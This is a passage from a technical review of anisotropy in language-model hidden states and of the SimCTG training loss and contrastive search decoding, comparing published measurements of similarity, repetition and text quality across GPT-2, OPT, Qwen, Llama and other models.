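The evidence on Llama is mixed. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, sampled words in sentences and found that neither Llama 2 7B nor Sheared-Llama, a cut-down 1.3-billion-parameter version, was isotropic. Similarity jumped in the second layer, fell back, stayed stable through the middle layers and rose again towards the end. In other families, Holmström and colleagues saw it drop at the end instead. Feng and colleagues had expected that letting Llama read in both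 directions would reduce anisotropy, but similarity rose in every layer.

### What the first token adds

Many studies describe a "compression valley" in the middle layers, where the hidden states of a text seem to collapse into very few dimensions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced most of this effect to the first token. They arranged the hidden states of one text as the rows of a matrix X, without subtracting the mean, and computed its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction's share is

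p_j = σ_j² / Σ_k σ_k²

The entropy of these shares is 0 if all rows lie on one line and grows as they spread out. If the first token's vector has squared length M and the other vectors have a total squared length R, they proved that

σ_1² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first token.

If M is large enough, a single token can make the text look almost one-dimensional. Suppose the first token's vector has length 3,000 and those of the 99 other tokens each have length 30. Then M is 9,000,000 and R is 89,100, so the largest direction has a share of at least 0.99, even if the other 99 vectors are all perpendicular to each other.

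In six models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and two Pythia models, the entropy fell at the same layers where the first token's vector grew sharply in length. To test whether this growth caused the drop, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations grow in several stages, and the compression disappeared entirely only when the researchers blocked every stage.

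This probably also affects an earlier finding. The Russian research institute AIRI summarises a study from the EACL 2024 conference in which the anisotropy of every decoder model (a model that, like GPT-2, predicts the next token) formed a bell curve across the layers, close to 1 in the middle and lower at both ends. The peak grew during training. The researchers subtracted the mean before computing singular values, but this does not remove the effect of one extreme vector, because that vector still lies far from the new centre.

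Cosine similarity can mislead in the same way if researchers average a text's vectors before comparing them. During the work for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), almost any two words had a cosine of about 1.000 in models that read from left to right, because one early token dominated every average. The final analysis therefore left out the first position.

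### The last token of a prompt

Studies that represent each prompt by one vector, the hidden state of its last token, get quite different results. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares these vectors across prompts in every layer except the last. The average cosine similarity stayed around 0.2 across these layers in a Llama and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. Other researchers had seen similarity rise over Llama's layers, but they compared tokens from the same prompt, which share a context and influence one another.

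In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and computed IsoScore on the last-token vectors. In all five, IsoScore rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or later part of the network, and then fell abruptly, between layers 23 and 24 in Qwen3-8B and between layers 16 and 17 in Llama 3.1 8B.

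The fall in isotropy reflects the questions separating into clusters, one for each answer letter. On an easy science test, answers decoded directly from the hidden states of Qwen3-8B were 33% accurate just before the fall and 96% accurate just after it. Models with steeper falls were more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 in absolute value across all models. When Coskun and colleagues artificially raised isotropy just after the fall, the clusters blurred and accuracy dropped significantly.

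These results do not contradict the cosine of 0.99 in the middle of Qwen3-8B. IsoScore ignores drift, and vectors from the last position of a long prompt do not include first tokens with massive activations. A peak also only shows where isotropy is highest within a network, and the variance there may still be far from even.

### Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba replaces attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates after each token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tested several ways of turning a sentence into one vector with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. When they used the raw state after the last token, the vectors for ten sentences about unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A classifier trained on these vectors to detect ungrammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences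 in the same class.

The model's token outputs, which the next layer receives, were more varied. Averaged over each sentence, they had a similarity of 0.453 for the same ten sentences, so Wagh and Singh attributed the anisotropy to the raw state rather than the whole network. But on a standard set of 1,500 sentence pairs, the same averaged outputs had a similarity of 0.9966, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. The higher figure also doesn't carry over to individual tokens, because averaging removes variation and leaves drift. If half of every token's squared length comes from drift and the rest is independent noise, two tokens have a cosine of 0.5, but the averages of two 20-token sentences have a cosine of 0.95. Mamba's recurrent state is clearly anisotropic, but it remains uncertain how anisotropic its token outputs are.

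### How much depends on the layer and the measure

The table sets some of these measurements side by side. The years are those of the studies.

| Model | Year | Layer | Measure | Value | Verdict it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2022 | final | within-sequence similarity | 0.90 | anisotropic |
| GPT-2 XL | 2022 | final | within-sequence similarity | 0.28 | fairly isotropic |
| OPT-6.7B | 2022 | final | within-sequence similarity | 0.30 | fairly isotropic |
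| OPT-6.7B | 2026 | 19 | corpus-level similarity | 0.99 | anisotropic |
| OPT-6.7B | 2026 | 19 | components for 98% of variance | 3,477 of 4,096 | variance widely spread |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2024 | final | corpus-level similarity | 0.14 | isotropic |
| Llama 3 8B | 2025 | middle | entropy of singular values | 0.02 bits | anisotropic |
| Gemma 2 | 2026 | deeper layers | spread relative to drift | 0.6 to 0.7 | anisotropic |
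| SmolLM3-3B | 2026 | 10 | corpus-level similarity | 0.99 | anisotropic |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 14 | corpus-level similarity | 0.99 | anisotropic |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 14 | components for 98% of variance | 2 of 4,096 | anisotropic |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 23 | IsoScore of last prompt tokens | highest of all layers | most isotropic here |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | final | corpus-level similarity, African languages | at least 0.69 | anisotropic |

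OPT-6.7B is the clearest example of anisotropy differing between layers. Its corpus-level similarity is 0.99 at layer 19 but at most about 0.30 in the final layer, since it can hardly exceed within-sequence similarity. The conclusions of Su and Collier and of Holmström and colleagues are therefore both right for this model, but for different layers. At layer 19, cosine similarity and the component count lead to opposite conclusions about anisotropy.

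The choice of layer does not fully explain the differences in measured similarity. Qwen3-8B has high similarity at both layers where researchers measured it, and GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL differ enormously at the same layer by the same measure. Contrastive search compares tokens at the final layer, so that layer matters most for the method. A middle-layer similarity of 0.99 does not hinder it as long as the last layers spread the vectors out again.

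Measurements of the newest open models are scarce, and there seem to be no published cosine figures for Llama 4, Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss or DeepSeek's large models. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the distances between hidden states resemble distances along the branches of a tree, rather than cosine similarity. Its ten models included a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further and that carries DeepSeek's name. In these ten models, too, the middle layers formed a long plateau, and the final layer usually differed sharply from it. Outside researchers cannot run such tests on closed models because the hidden states are not public.

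### Why GPT-2 small differs from GPT-2 large

OpenAI gave its four GPT-2 models the same basic design, vocabulary and training loss, and tied the input and output tables in each. These shared choices cannot explain why the two smaller models scored 0.10 and 0.25 while the two larger ones scored about 0.70.

Size alone doesn't explain the anisotropy either. OPT-125M scored 0.75, GPT-Neo 125M scored 0.68, and small GPT-2-type models in Spanish, French and Portuguese scored 0.76 or 0.77. A German and a Dutch model in Su and Collier's list, which scored 0.83 and 0.80, appear from their names to be fine-tuned versions of an existing GPT-2. If they started from OpenAI's small English model, further training on other text removed its anisotropy.

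Timkey and van Schijndel found that three outlier coordinates supply 97% of the average cosine similarity in the last layer of GPT-2 small. It is still unclear why these coordinates came to dominate there and not in the larger models. The two smallest Pythia models also end up anisotropic. In the 70M model, the change began partway through training, as a shared vector in the final normalisation grew. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained GPT-2-style models of 125 million parameters from scratch, and these also developed strong drift, but the researchers measured it in the embedding matrix and not in the hidden states.

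Su and Collier suggested that training data, initial weights or optimisation might be responsible and left the question to later work. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints, so nobody can check when the small model's representations became anisotropic. It also released only one trained model of each size, so chance differences between training runs could have played a part.

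## The SimCTG loss, which trains token representations apart

SimCTG adds a term to maximum likelihood training that penalises similarity between the representations of different tokens in the same text. In the smallest GPT-2, it lowered the average similarity between these representations in the final layer from 0.86 to 0.18 and barely changed perplexity. Under greedy and beam search, the retrained model repeated itself almost as much as before.

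### The reasoning behind it

Su and colleagues blamed GPT-2's repetition on the closeness of its final-layer token vectors, which have cosine similarities above 0.95 within a sentence, so they added a loss term that keeps the vectors apart. The term comes from contrastive learning, a family of methods common in image recognition that pull a vector towards a "positive" example and push it away from "negative" ones. SimCTG uses the token's own vector as the positive example and all the other tokens in the same text as negatives. Since a vector cannot get any closer to itself, in practice the method only pushes vectors apart.

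### The loss

For a text of n tokens with final-layer representations h_1 … h_n, the contrastive term is

L_CL = 1/(n² − n) × Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} max(0, ρ − cos(h_i, h_i) + cos(h_i, h_j))

The number ρ is the margin. A vector's cosine similarity with itself is always 1, so each pair simply contributes

max(0, ρ − 1 + cos(h_i, h_j))

The full SimCTG loss is L_MLE + L_CL, with equal weight on both terms.

A pair adds to the loss only if its cosine exceeds 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0 the limit is 1, which no cosine can exceed, so every term is 0 and training is ordinary maximum likelihood. With ρ = 0.5, the value Su and colleagues chose, the loss affects only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. With ρ = 1 it affects every pair with a positive cosine.

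For example, three tokens could have the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.28, 0.96), all of length 1. The cosine similarity is 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.28 for A and C. At ρ = 0.5, these pairs contribute 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the loss is their average, 0.2.

Gradient descent then turns A away from B and C away from B. B itself stays where it is, because the pushes from A and C are equal and opposite. If the vectors could move freely, one step with a learning rate of 0.5 would take A to (1, −0.1) and C to about (0.18, 0.99). The cosines of A and C with B fall to 0.74, and the loss falls to 0.16. The cosine between A and C drops from 0.28 to 0.08, although the loss never penalised that pair. (In a real model the gradient changes the network's weights, which every token shares, so the vectors cannot move independently.)

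Two properties of the loss matter for a model like GPT-2 small, whose token representations are crowded together. First, if two tokens each have a cosine of 0.95 with a third, their cosine with each other is at least 0.805, so every pair inside a narrow cone is over the limit. Second, the loss pushes the closest pairs apart most weakly, because the gradient of a cosine with respect to one of its vectors has a size proportional to the sine of the angle between them. That sine is 0.87 for a cosine of 0.5, 0.31 for a cosine of 0.95, and 0 for identical vectors, which would get no push.

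The loss applies to repeated words too. If "the" occurs twice in a passage and its two vectors have a cosine of 0.7, that pair contributes 0.2, as would a pair of different words with the same cosine. To reduce the loss, the model has to represent the two occurrences differently, according to their contexts. This is awkward for contrastive search, which relies on similarity to detect repeated words.

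Texts that legitimately repeat a name or a technical term also incur more loss than texts that do not.

### Effects on similarity and perplexity

Su and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-103 for 40,000 steps, once with maximum likelihood alone and once with the SimCTG loss at ρ = 0.5. In the final layer, the similarity between token representations within a sequence was 0.86 after maximum likelihood training and 0.18 after SimCTG training.

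An average similarity of 0.86 means that at least 72% of the pairs were over the limit of 0.5, since no pair can exceed 1 and the others are at most 0.5. The contrastive term was therefore at least 0.36. The likelihood term was about 3.19 (the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity), so the contrastive term made up roughly a tenth of the total loss.

Drift may explain why the similarity fell to 0.18 even though the loss stops pushing tokens apart at 0.5. Suppose a shared component makes up a fraction f of every vector's squared length, and the remaining parts of two tokens have a cosine of c. The full cosine is then f + (1 − f)c. For closely related tokens with c = 0.4, the full cosine drops to 0.5 only when f falls to about 0.17. Unrelated tokens, with c near 0, then also have a cosine of about 0.17. A network that satisfies the loss by shrinking the shared component would therefore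 end up with an average similarity far below 0.5.

The SimCTG model's token similarities differed noticeably from those of the ordinarily trained model only in the last layer. This is unsurprising, since the loss is computed only from the final-layer representations, which the last layer and the final normalisation can change without affecting earlier layers.

Perplexity fell slightly, from 24.32 to 23.82, which reduces the loss per token by 0.02, or less than 1%. Su and colleagues also varied the margin ρ between 0.1 and 1.0. Every setting gave a lower perplexity than ordinary training, and ρ = 0.5 gave the lowest. Their explanation is that a small margin leaves the representations too crowded and a large one spreads them too much.

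An independent re-implementation did not reproduce the gain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, used SimCTG as a baseline for their own training loss. They followed the official code and trained the same GPT-2 model on the same dataset, but for 50,000 steps and on 512-token passages. Perplexity was 18.01 with ordinary training and 18.12 with SimCTG. On 50-token passages it was 25.95 and 26.10. Perplexity was lower on the long passages mostly because of the extra context, so only the differences between the two training methods can be compared with the results of Su and colleagues. SimCTG was slightly better than ordinary training in Su and colleagues' study and slightly worse in this one, which suggests that its effect on prediction is close to zero.

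### How similarity can fall without changing a prediction

The SimCTG loss can fall to zero without changing the model's predictions. For example, two positions in a text could have the representations (10, 1) and (10, −1), in a model whose vocabulary has only two tokens, with the unembedding vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). The representations have a cosine of 0.98, so at ρ = 0.5 their loss is 0.48. The two tokens score 1 and −1 at the first position, and −1 and 1 at the second. Shrinking the first coordinate of both representations from 10 to 0.5 lowers the cosine to −0.6 and the loss to 0. The scores stay the same because they don't depend on the first coordinate, so greedy search would pick the same tokens as before.

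GPT-2 small is close to this situation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the outlier coordinates that dominate similarity in its last layer have almost no influence on its predictions. Training can shrink those coordinates directly through the learned multipliers in the final normalisation. If SimCTG training mainly did this, that would explain why only the last layer changed and why perplexity hardly moved, and we would expect little change in repetition. This is a conjecture, which one could test by computing each coordinate's contribution to the similarity before and after SimCTG training.

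### Repetition under greedy, beam and nucleus decoding

To test repetition, Su and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and let it write up to 128 more. Jiang and colleagues prompted with 50 tokens and generated 100. The table gives rep-2, the percentage of duplicate pairs of consecutive tokens. The two studies count duplicates somewhat differently, so figures are comparable only within the same study.

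| Study | Decoding | Ordinary training | SimCTG | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Greedy search | 69.21 | 67.36 | 3.92 |
| Su and colleagues | Beam search | 71.94 | 70.32 | 3.92 |
| Su and colleagues | Nucleus sampling | 4.45 | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Greedy search | 60.12 | 58.92 | 7.25 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Beam search | 69.70 | 68.02 | 7.25 |

Under greedy search, the SimCTG model of Su and colleagues still had a rep-2 of 67.36, against 69.21 for the ordinary model. It also kept looping under beam search. In all four comparisons that involve greedy or beam search, SimCTG closed only 2 to 3% of the gap to human text. Longer repeats also fell only slightly. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, the share of duplicate 4-grams under greedy search went from 50.93% to 49.54%, compared with 1.14% in human text. Vocabulary barely grew. Across the whole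 test set, the SimCTG model used 13,005 distinct tokens under greedy search, the ordinary model 12,787 and the human writers 19,034.

Each study compares one SimCTG run with one ordinary run, and both studies use the smallest GPT-2. A gap of one or two points between single runs could be chance. But SimCTG did slightly better in every row, in two separate implementations, so a small real reduction in repetition is more likely than none. The data rule out a large reduction for this model. Average similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.18, about as big a drop as one could hope for, yet greedy search still produced text far closer to a loop than to human writing.

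Nucleus sampling produced little repetition with either training method. The SimCTG figure is slightly closer to the human one, but the starting figure of 4.45 left little room for improvement.

Jiang and colleagues also plotted the probability that each model assigned to the words it generated and to the words already in the context, averaged over ten passages from the test set. The ordinary model's plot had clear stripes, which mark repeated phrases, and the probabilities rose towards the end of the passage. SimCTG's plot looked much the same, and the rise was especially marked. Holtzman and colleagues had found this self-reinforcement in GPT-2 Large, and training the representations apart did not stop it.

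The form of the loss makes this less surprising. It contains no probabilities, so the model can lower it without making any repeated word less likely. Training also computes the loss on human text, in which only about 4% of consecutive token pairs are duplicates, so it never includes the model's own loops and cannot correct them. Jiang and colleagues drew a related distinction between methods that contrast hidden states at different positions, as SimCTG does, and their own method, which contrasts the correct token's score with the scores of recently used tokens.

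SimCTG made a large difference only when combined with contrastive search, which uses the similarities directly to pick each word. Jiang and colleagues measured a rep-2 of 6.52 for the SimCTG model with that decoding rule.

### What the extra term costs

For short texts, the contrastive term adds little computation. With 256 tokens and 768-dimensional vectors, computing all pairwise cosines takes about 50 million multiplications. Ordinary training already scores the whole GPT-2 vocabulary at each of the 256 positions, which takes about 9.9 billion, so the cosines add about half a percent to the multiplications needed for that scoring alone.

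However, the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 32,000 tokens has about a billion ordered pairs, and storing one 32-bit number for each takes around 4 gigabytes. Training on long documents would therefore require sampling pairs or restricting them to a window.

For an existing model, the main drawback of SimCTG is the additional round of training. Su and Collier called this training an obvious downside of the original proposal and computationally prohibitive for models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This was one of their reasons for checking whether other models needed it.

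### A larger GPT-2 with little to correct

Su and Collier repeated the WikiText-103 experiment with GPT-2 Large, whose within-sequence similarity is about 0.30 before training. Unlike an average of 0.86, this does not guarantee that any pair is above 0.5, so the contrastive term may have had very few pairs to push apart. They trained one copy with maximum likelihood and one with SimCTG, for 40,000 steps each, and generated text from both with contrastive search.

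| GPT-2 Large, contrastive search | Ordinary training | SimCTG |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity (%) | 92.48 | 92.24 |
| MAUVE (%) | 85.66 | 85.32 |
| Average length in tokens | 108.97 | 110.34 |
| Coherence | −1.46 | −1.43 |

Coherence here is the average log-probability that a separate model, Meta's OPT, gives to the generated text after the prompt. Values closer to 0 are better. The two models were practically indistinguishable. Human raters often had no preference, and the rest of their choices were split almost evenly between the two. Su and Collier concluded that contrastive search may work without SimCTG on a model that is already isotropic, but that an anisotropic model such as GPT-2 small needs it.

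The comparison did not test greedy or beam search. Only two of the 38 models in the survey were clearly anisotropic, so few others would need SimCTG for contrastive search.

### SimCTG on Qwen models in 2026

Researchers still use the SimCTG loss, usually with the original margin of 0.5. Later results are mixed and come from tasks quite different from continuing a Wikipedia article.

In *news-crawler-LM*, Stolzenburg, Golde and colleagues (2026) trained small models to extract the text of news articles from web pages. They added the contrastive term because language models are prone to repetition in long outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without the term and compared the results on articles from publishers not seen in training. The scores in the table below measure how closely the output matches a reference, and higher is better. BLEU counts shared runs of words, and ROUGE-L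 measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

| Task and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SimCTG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, BLEU | 0.590 | 0.623 |
| Plain text, ROUGE-L | 0.677 | 0.707 |
| Structured JSON, BLEU | 0.309 | 0.276 |
| Structured JSON, ROUGE-L | 0.598 | 0.552 |
| Structured JSON, F1 for the extracted fields | 0.595 | 0.542 |

SimCTG helped when the output was plain text and hurt by about as much when it was JSON, a format with named fields for the headline, author and so on. Stolzenburg and colleagues suggested only that the contrastive objective may be less useful for structured output. One possible reason is that JSON repeats the same quotation marks, brackets and commas throughout, and the loss pushes their representations apart. The share of valid JSON outputs rose from 64.4% to 65.6%, but these percentages match 58 and 59 valid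 outputs out of 90, so the difference may be a single document.

They also report less repetition, which they attribute to the contrastive loss. In 76.7% of their final model's outputs, runs of five tokens rarely recurred, compared with 66.7% for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the final model started from a different base, ReaderLM-v2, a version of Qwen2.5 that had already been trained further on web pages. Because both the base model and the loss differ, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. A cleaner test would have compared the repetition rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without SimCTG, as the table does for accuracy.

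The largest model in these experiments is Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters. *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) uses SimCTG as a baseline for a method that trains models to hold conversations in a given style. The baseline adds the contrastive term, again with ρ = 0.5, to ordinary fine-tuning and changes nothing else. Another language model rated the replies to 1,332 test prompts on several qualities, including the strength of the style, and SimCTG scored close to ordinary fine-tuning. The loss therefore brought no general benefit to a modern model's output in this test of style and variety in dialogue. The test did not count loops, so the effect on repetition at that scale remains unmeasured.

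## Contrastive search, which uses the representations when choosing words

Most of the improvement that Su and colleagues reported came from contrastive search, the decoding rule they proposed alongside SimCTG training. The rule lowers the score of a candidate token whose representation closely resembles that of a token already in the text. It works well on models whose final-layer representations are spread out, but much less well on models such as GPT-2 small, whose representations are crowded together.

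### The rule, step by step

To choose each new token, the program

1. takes the k tokens that the model rates most probable, with k usually between 3 and 10;
2. appends each candidate to the text and runs the model to get the candidate's final-layer representation;
3. compares that representation with those of all earlier tokens, including the prompt's, and keeps the highest cosine similarity, called the degeneration penalty;
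4. computes a score for each candidate and picks the one with the highest score.

The score of candidate v is

score(v) = (1 − α) × p(v) − α × max_j cos(h_v, h_j)

where p(v) is its probability and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the rule is greedy search. It involves no randomness, so the same prompt always gives the same text.

In an example with α = 0.6, candidate A has probability 0.50 and a highest cosine of 0.98, because it would repeat an earlier phrase. Candidate B has probability 0.30 and a highest cosine of 0.40. A scores 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.98 = −0.39 and B scores 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12, so contrastive search picks B. If B's cosine were 0.97, as it might be in a crowded space, B would score −0.46 and contrastive search would pick A, as greedy search does.

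In general, a less probable candidate B overtakes A when

cos_A − cos_B > ((1 − α)/α) × (p_A − p_B)

At α = 0.6 the factor is 2/3, so a cosine gap of more than 0.13 overturns a probability gap of 0.20. When the model is almost certain of the next token, as with the second half of a name, the probability gap can be 0.93. Overturning that requires a cosine gap of more than 0.62, which rarely occurs. The rule can therefore repeat names and technical terms where they are needed. In one sample from Su and colleagues, a passage about a video game, it used the name "Tetris" several times without falling into a loop.

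The same inequality limits the rule's ability to break a loop that has already started. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Once the repeated token has a probability of 0.99, an alternative needs a cosine at least 0.65 lower to be chosen. Contrastive search must therefore act early, while alternatives to the repeated phrase are still fairly probable.

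### Why the rule needs spread-out representations

Drift weakens the penalty by changing the cosine from c to f + (1 − f)c, where f is the drift's share of the squared length. The added f is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice, but the factor 1 − f shrinks the differences between the candidates' cosines. Setting α = 0.6 when f = 0.9 has the same effect as setting α = 0.13 without drift.

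A larger α (about 0.94 when f = 0.9) could make up for this if drift were the only problem. But in GPT-2 small, a few outlier coordinates dominate the cosines, and their values vary from token to token. A large α would magnify those variations too, including those unrelated to repetition.

Su and Collier measured how well the penalty separates candidates. At each step they computed

√( (1/k) Σ_v (penalty_v − mean penalty)² )

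and averaged it over many texts. They call this the variance of the degeneration penalty, although the square root makes it a standard deviation. Five candidates with penalties of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96 have a value of 0.006. Penalties of 0.98, 0.62, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40 give 0.20.

The measured values were close to 0 in the two smaller GPT-2 models and clearly higher in the two larger ones. Among GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, more isotropic models had higher values. The drift formula predicts this because it multiplies every difference between penalties by 1 − f. However, a high value only means that the penalty can change the choice, not that it falls on the repetitive candidates.

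Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues (2024) found the same divide in generated text when they applied the rule with α = 0.6 to three unmodified GPT-2 models in *Adaptive Contrastive Search*. On news prompts, diversity was 93.7% for GPT-2 XL, 93.8% for GPT-2 Large and 3.7% for GPT-2 Medium. On Wikipedia and story prompts, GPT-2 Medium scored 2.3% and 1.2%, and its texts looked like the output of greedy or beam search. Garces Arias and colleagues suspected that the model's low isotropy was the cause, which fits the isotropy score of 0.25 that Su and Collier reported for it.

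### What it costs

Greedy search runs the model on one new token per step, while contrastive search runs it on k candidates, which it can process in parallel. The chosen candidate doesn't need another run, because its representation is also used to predict the next token. The cosine comparisons add little computation relative to the model runs.

Su and colleagues timed the methods while generating one text at a time. Greedy search was fastest. Contrastive search took about as long as beam search when k and the beam width were at most about 6, and was faster than beam search at larger values. These timings probably understate the computation needed on a busy server, where the k candidates occupy parallel capacity that could otherwise serve other users. With k = 5, contrastive search could use nearly five times as much computation as greedy search.

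### GPT-2 small with and without SimCTG

In their main test, Su and colleagues continued Wikipedia passages with the smallest GPT-2, using k = 8 and α = 0.6. Five graders also rated continuations of 200 passages for coherence (whether the text fits the prompt), fluency and informativeness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training and decoding | rep-2 | MAUVE | Perplexity of the text | Coherence | Fluency | Informativeness |
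|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, nucleus | 4.45 | 0.90 | 49.71 | 2.92 | 3.32 | 3.91 |
| Ordinary, contrastive | 44.20 | 0.18 | 9.90 | 2.78 | 2.29 | 2.56 |
| SimCTG, nucleus | 4.05 | 0.92 | 47.19 | 2.96 | 3.34 | 3.96 |
| SimCTG, contrastive | 3.93 | 0.94 | 18.26 | 3.25 | 3.57 | 3.96 |
| Human text | 3.92 | 1.00 | 24.01 | 3.70 | 3.71 | 4.21 |

Without SimCTG, contrastive search reduced rep-2 from greedy search's 69.21 to 44.20, which closes 38% of the gap to human text. With SimCTG, it closed the whole gap. SimCTG alone was not enough either, since it hardly reduced repetition under greedy search. Su and colleagues used the same α for both models, so the ordinary model might have done somewhat better with a higher α.

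Contrastive search produced text that followed better from the prompt than nucleus sampling did. Graders rated its text significantly higher for coherence and fluency, and the perplexity was closer to that of human text. With GPT-2 Large trained the same way, fluency reached 3.66, which was not significantly different from the human score.

Su and colleagues also tested nucleus sampling with other values of p. With p at 0.7 or below, the perplexity of the sampled text was close to the human value, but diversity was much too low. With p at 0.95 or above, diversity was right but perplexity was far too high. Contrastive search came close to human text on both measures for any α from 0.5 to 0.8. Su and colleagues recommend that range, with k between 5 and 10, and found that α matters more than k.

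### Dialogue, and a Chinese model that needed no retraining

Su and colleagues then tested replies in conversations from two datasets, LCCC in Chinese and DailyDialog in English. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model for each language on the matching dataset, with and without SimCTG. Five annotators rated the replies to 200 conversations on the same three scales.

| Training and decoding | Chinese: coherence, fluency, informativeness | English: coherence, fluency, informativeness |
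|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, greedy | 3.01, 3.27, 1.97 | 3.28, 3.51, 2.92 |
| Ordinary, contrastive | 3.28, 3.84, 3.06 | 3.27, 3.41, 2.82 |
| SimCTG, contrastive | 3.32, 3.96, 3.13 | 3.73, 3.85, 3.46 |
| Human reply | 3.42, 3.76, 3.20 | 4.11, 3.98, 3.74 |

In English, contrastive search on a model trained without SimCTG scored about the same as greedy search, as expected when token representations are close together. In Chinese, it scored much better than greedy search on such a model, and SimCTG training improved the results very little. The Chinese model's final-layer token similarity was about the same with and without SimCTG.

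Su and colleagues guessed that the writing system was responsible, because English models split words into pieces that appear in many different contexts, while the Chinese model's tokens are whole characters. Their English results contradict this. Within-sequence similarity was only 0.20 for GPT-2 Large after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.22 for a transformer the size of GPT-2 small trained from scratch on the Wikipedia data with the ordinary loss. Contrastive search worked on both without SimCTG, with diversity scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

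### Tests on unmodified models

Su and Collier's survey found few anisotropic final layers, so they tested contrastive search on models without SimCTG training. They first had GPT-2 Large continue 40-token openings of web documents.

| Decoding | Diversity (%) | MAUVE (%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 50 | 91.33 | 89.64 | −2.35 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 93.61 | 87.89 | −2.88 |
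| Contrastive search, k = 5, α = 0.6 | 92.54 | 87.26 | −1.52 |

Contrastive search led only on coherence, a log-probability score computed with OPT. This is weak evidence of quality, because a method that picks among the five most probable tokens will nearly always score well on it. Greedy search scores even higher, although its text falls into repetitive loops.

The human comparisons are more convincing. Graders saw pairs of texts for 200 prompts. They preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling in 64.2% of comparisons and nucleus sampling in 20.3%, with no preference in the rest. When the alternative was top-k sampling, they preferred contrastive search in 68.7% and top-k sampling in 16.6%. When it was the human continuation, they preferred contrastive search in 19.9% and the human text in 22.2%, a difference that was not significant.

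A second test used GPT-2-type models in 16 languages, with prompts of 16 tokens and continuations of up to 64. Graders preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling in every language, by 92.7% to 2.4% in Chinese and by 48.2% to 30.5% in Russian. They preferred human text to contrastive search in Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Russian, and showed no significant preference between the two in the other 12 languages. A story has little chance to become incoherent in such short continuations, so this test is weak evidence about longer texts.

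Fluent text can also be false. When GPT-2 Large continued the words "DeepMind Company is" with contrastive search, it correctly wrote that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, but it wrongly named "Andy Ng" as a co-founder of DeepMind.

Su and Collier then tested contrastive search on tasks with a more definite right answer. They scored OPT models' summaries of BBC news articles with ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference summary. They scored German-to-English translations with BLEU, and code by the number of problems solved in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Higher is better on all three measures.

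| Task | Model | Contrastive | Beam | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, no examples in the prompt | OPT-350M | 1.11 | 1.46 | 5.26 |
| Summaries, no examples in the prompt | OPT-1.3B | 16.76 | 11.35 | 12.56 |
| Summaries, no examples in the prompt | OPT-2.7B | 4.95 | 5.76 | 6.59 |
| Summaries, two examples in the prompt | OPT-2.7B | 29.02 | 25.85 | 19.07 |
| Code, % of problems solved | CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | 21.95 | 18.90 | 10.98 |
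| Translation, eight examples in the prompt | OPT-2.7B | 13.52 | 14.59 | 8.36 |
| Translation | dedicated translation model | 32.61 | 33.98 | 30.22 |

The summarisation tests that contrastive search lost matter little, because the scores were so low that the models were hardly summarising at all. With one or two examples in the prompt, contrastive search had the best average score at every model size. At 2.7 billion parameters, it was four to five points ahead of beam search with two of the three selections of examples and tied with it with the third.

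Contrastive search has a small lead in code generation. It solved 36 problems and beam search solved 31. With a CodeGen model of 350 million parameters, it solved 25 and beam search solved 24. Su and Collier left out greedy search, an obvious baseline for code. They used a milder setting, k = 3 and α = 0.4, for both code and translation.

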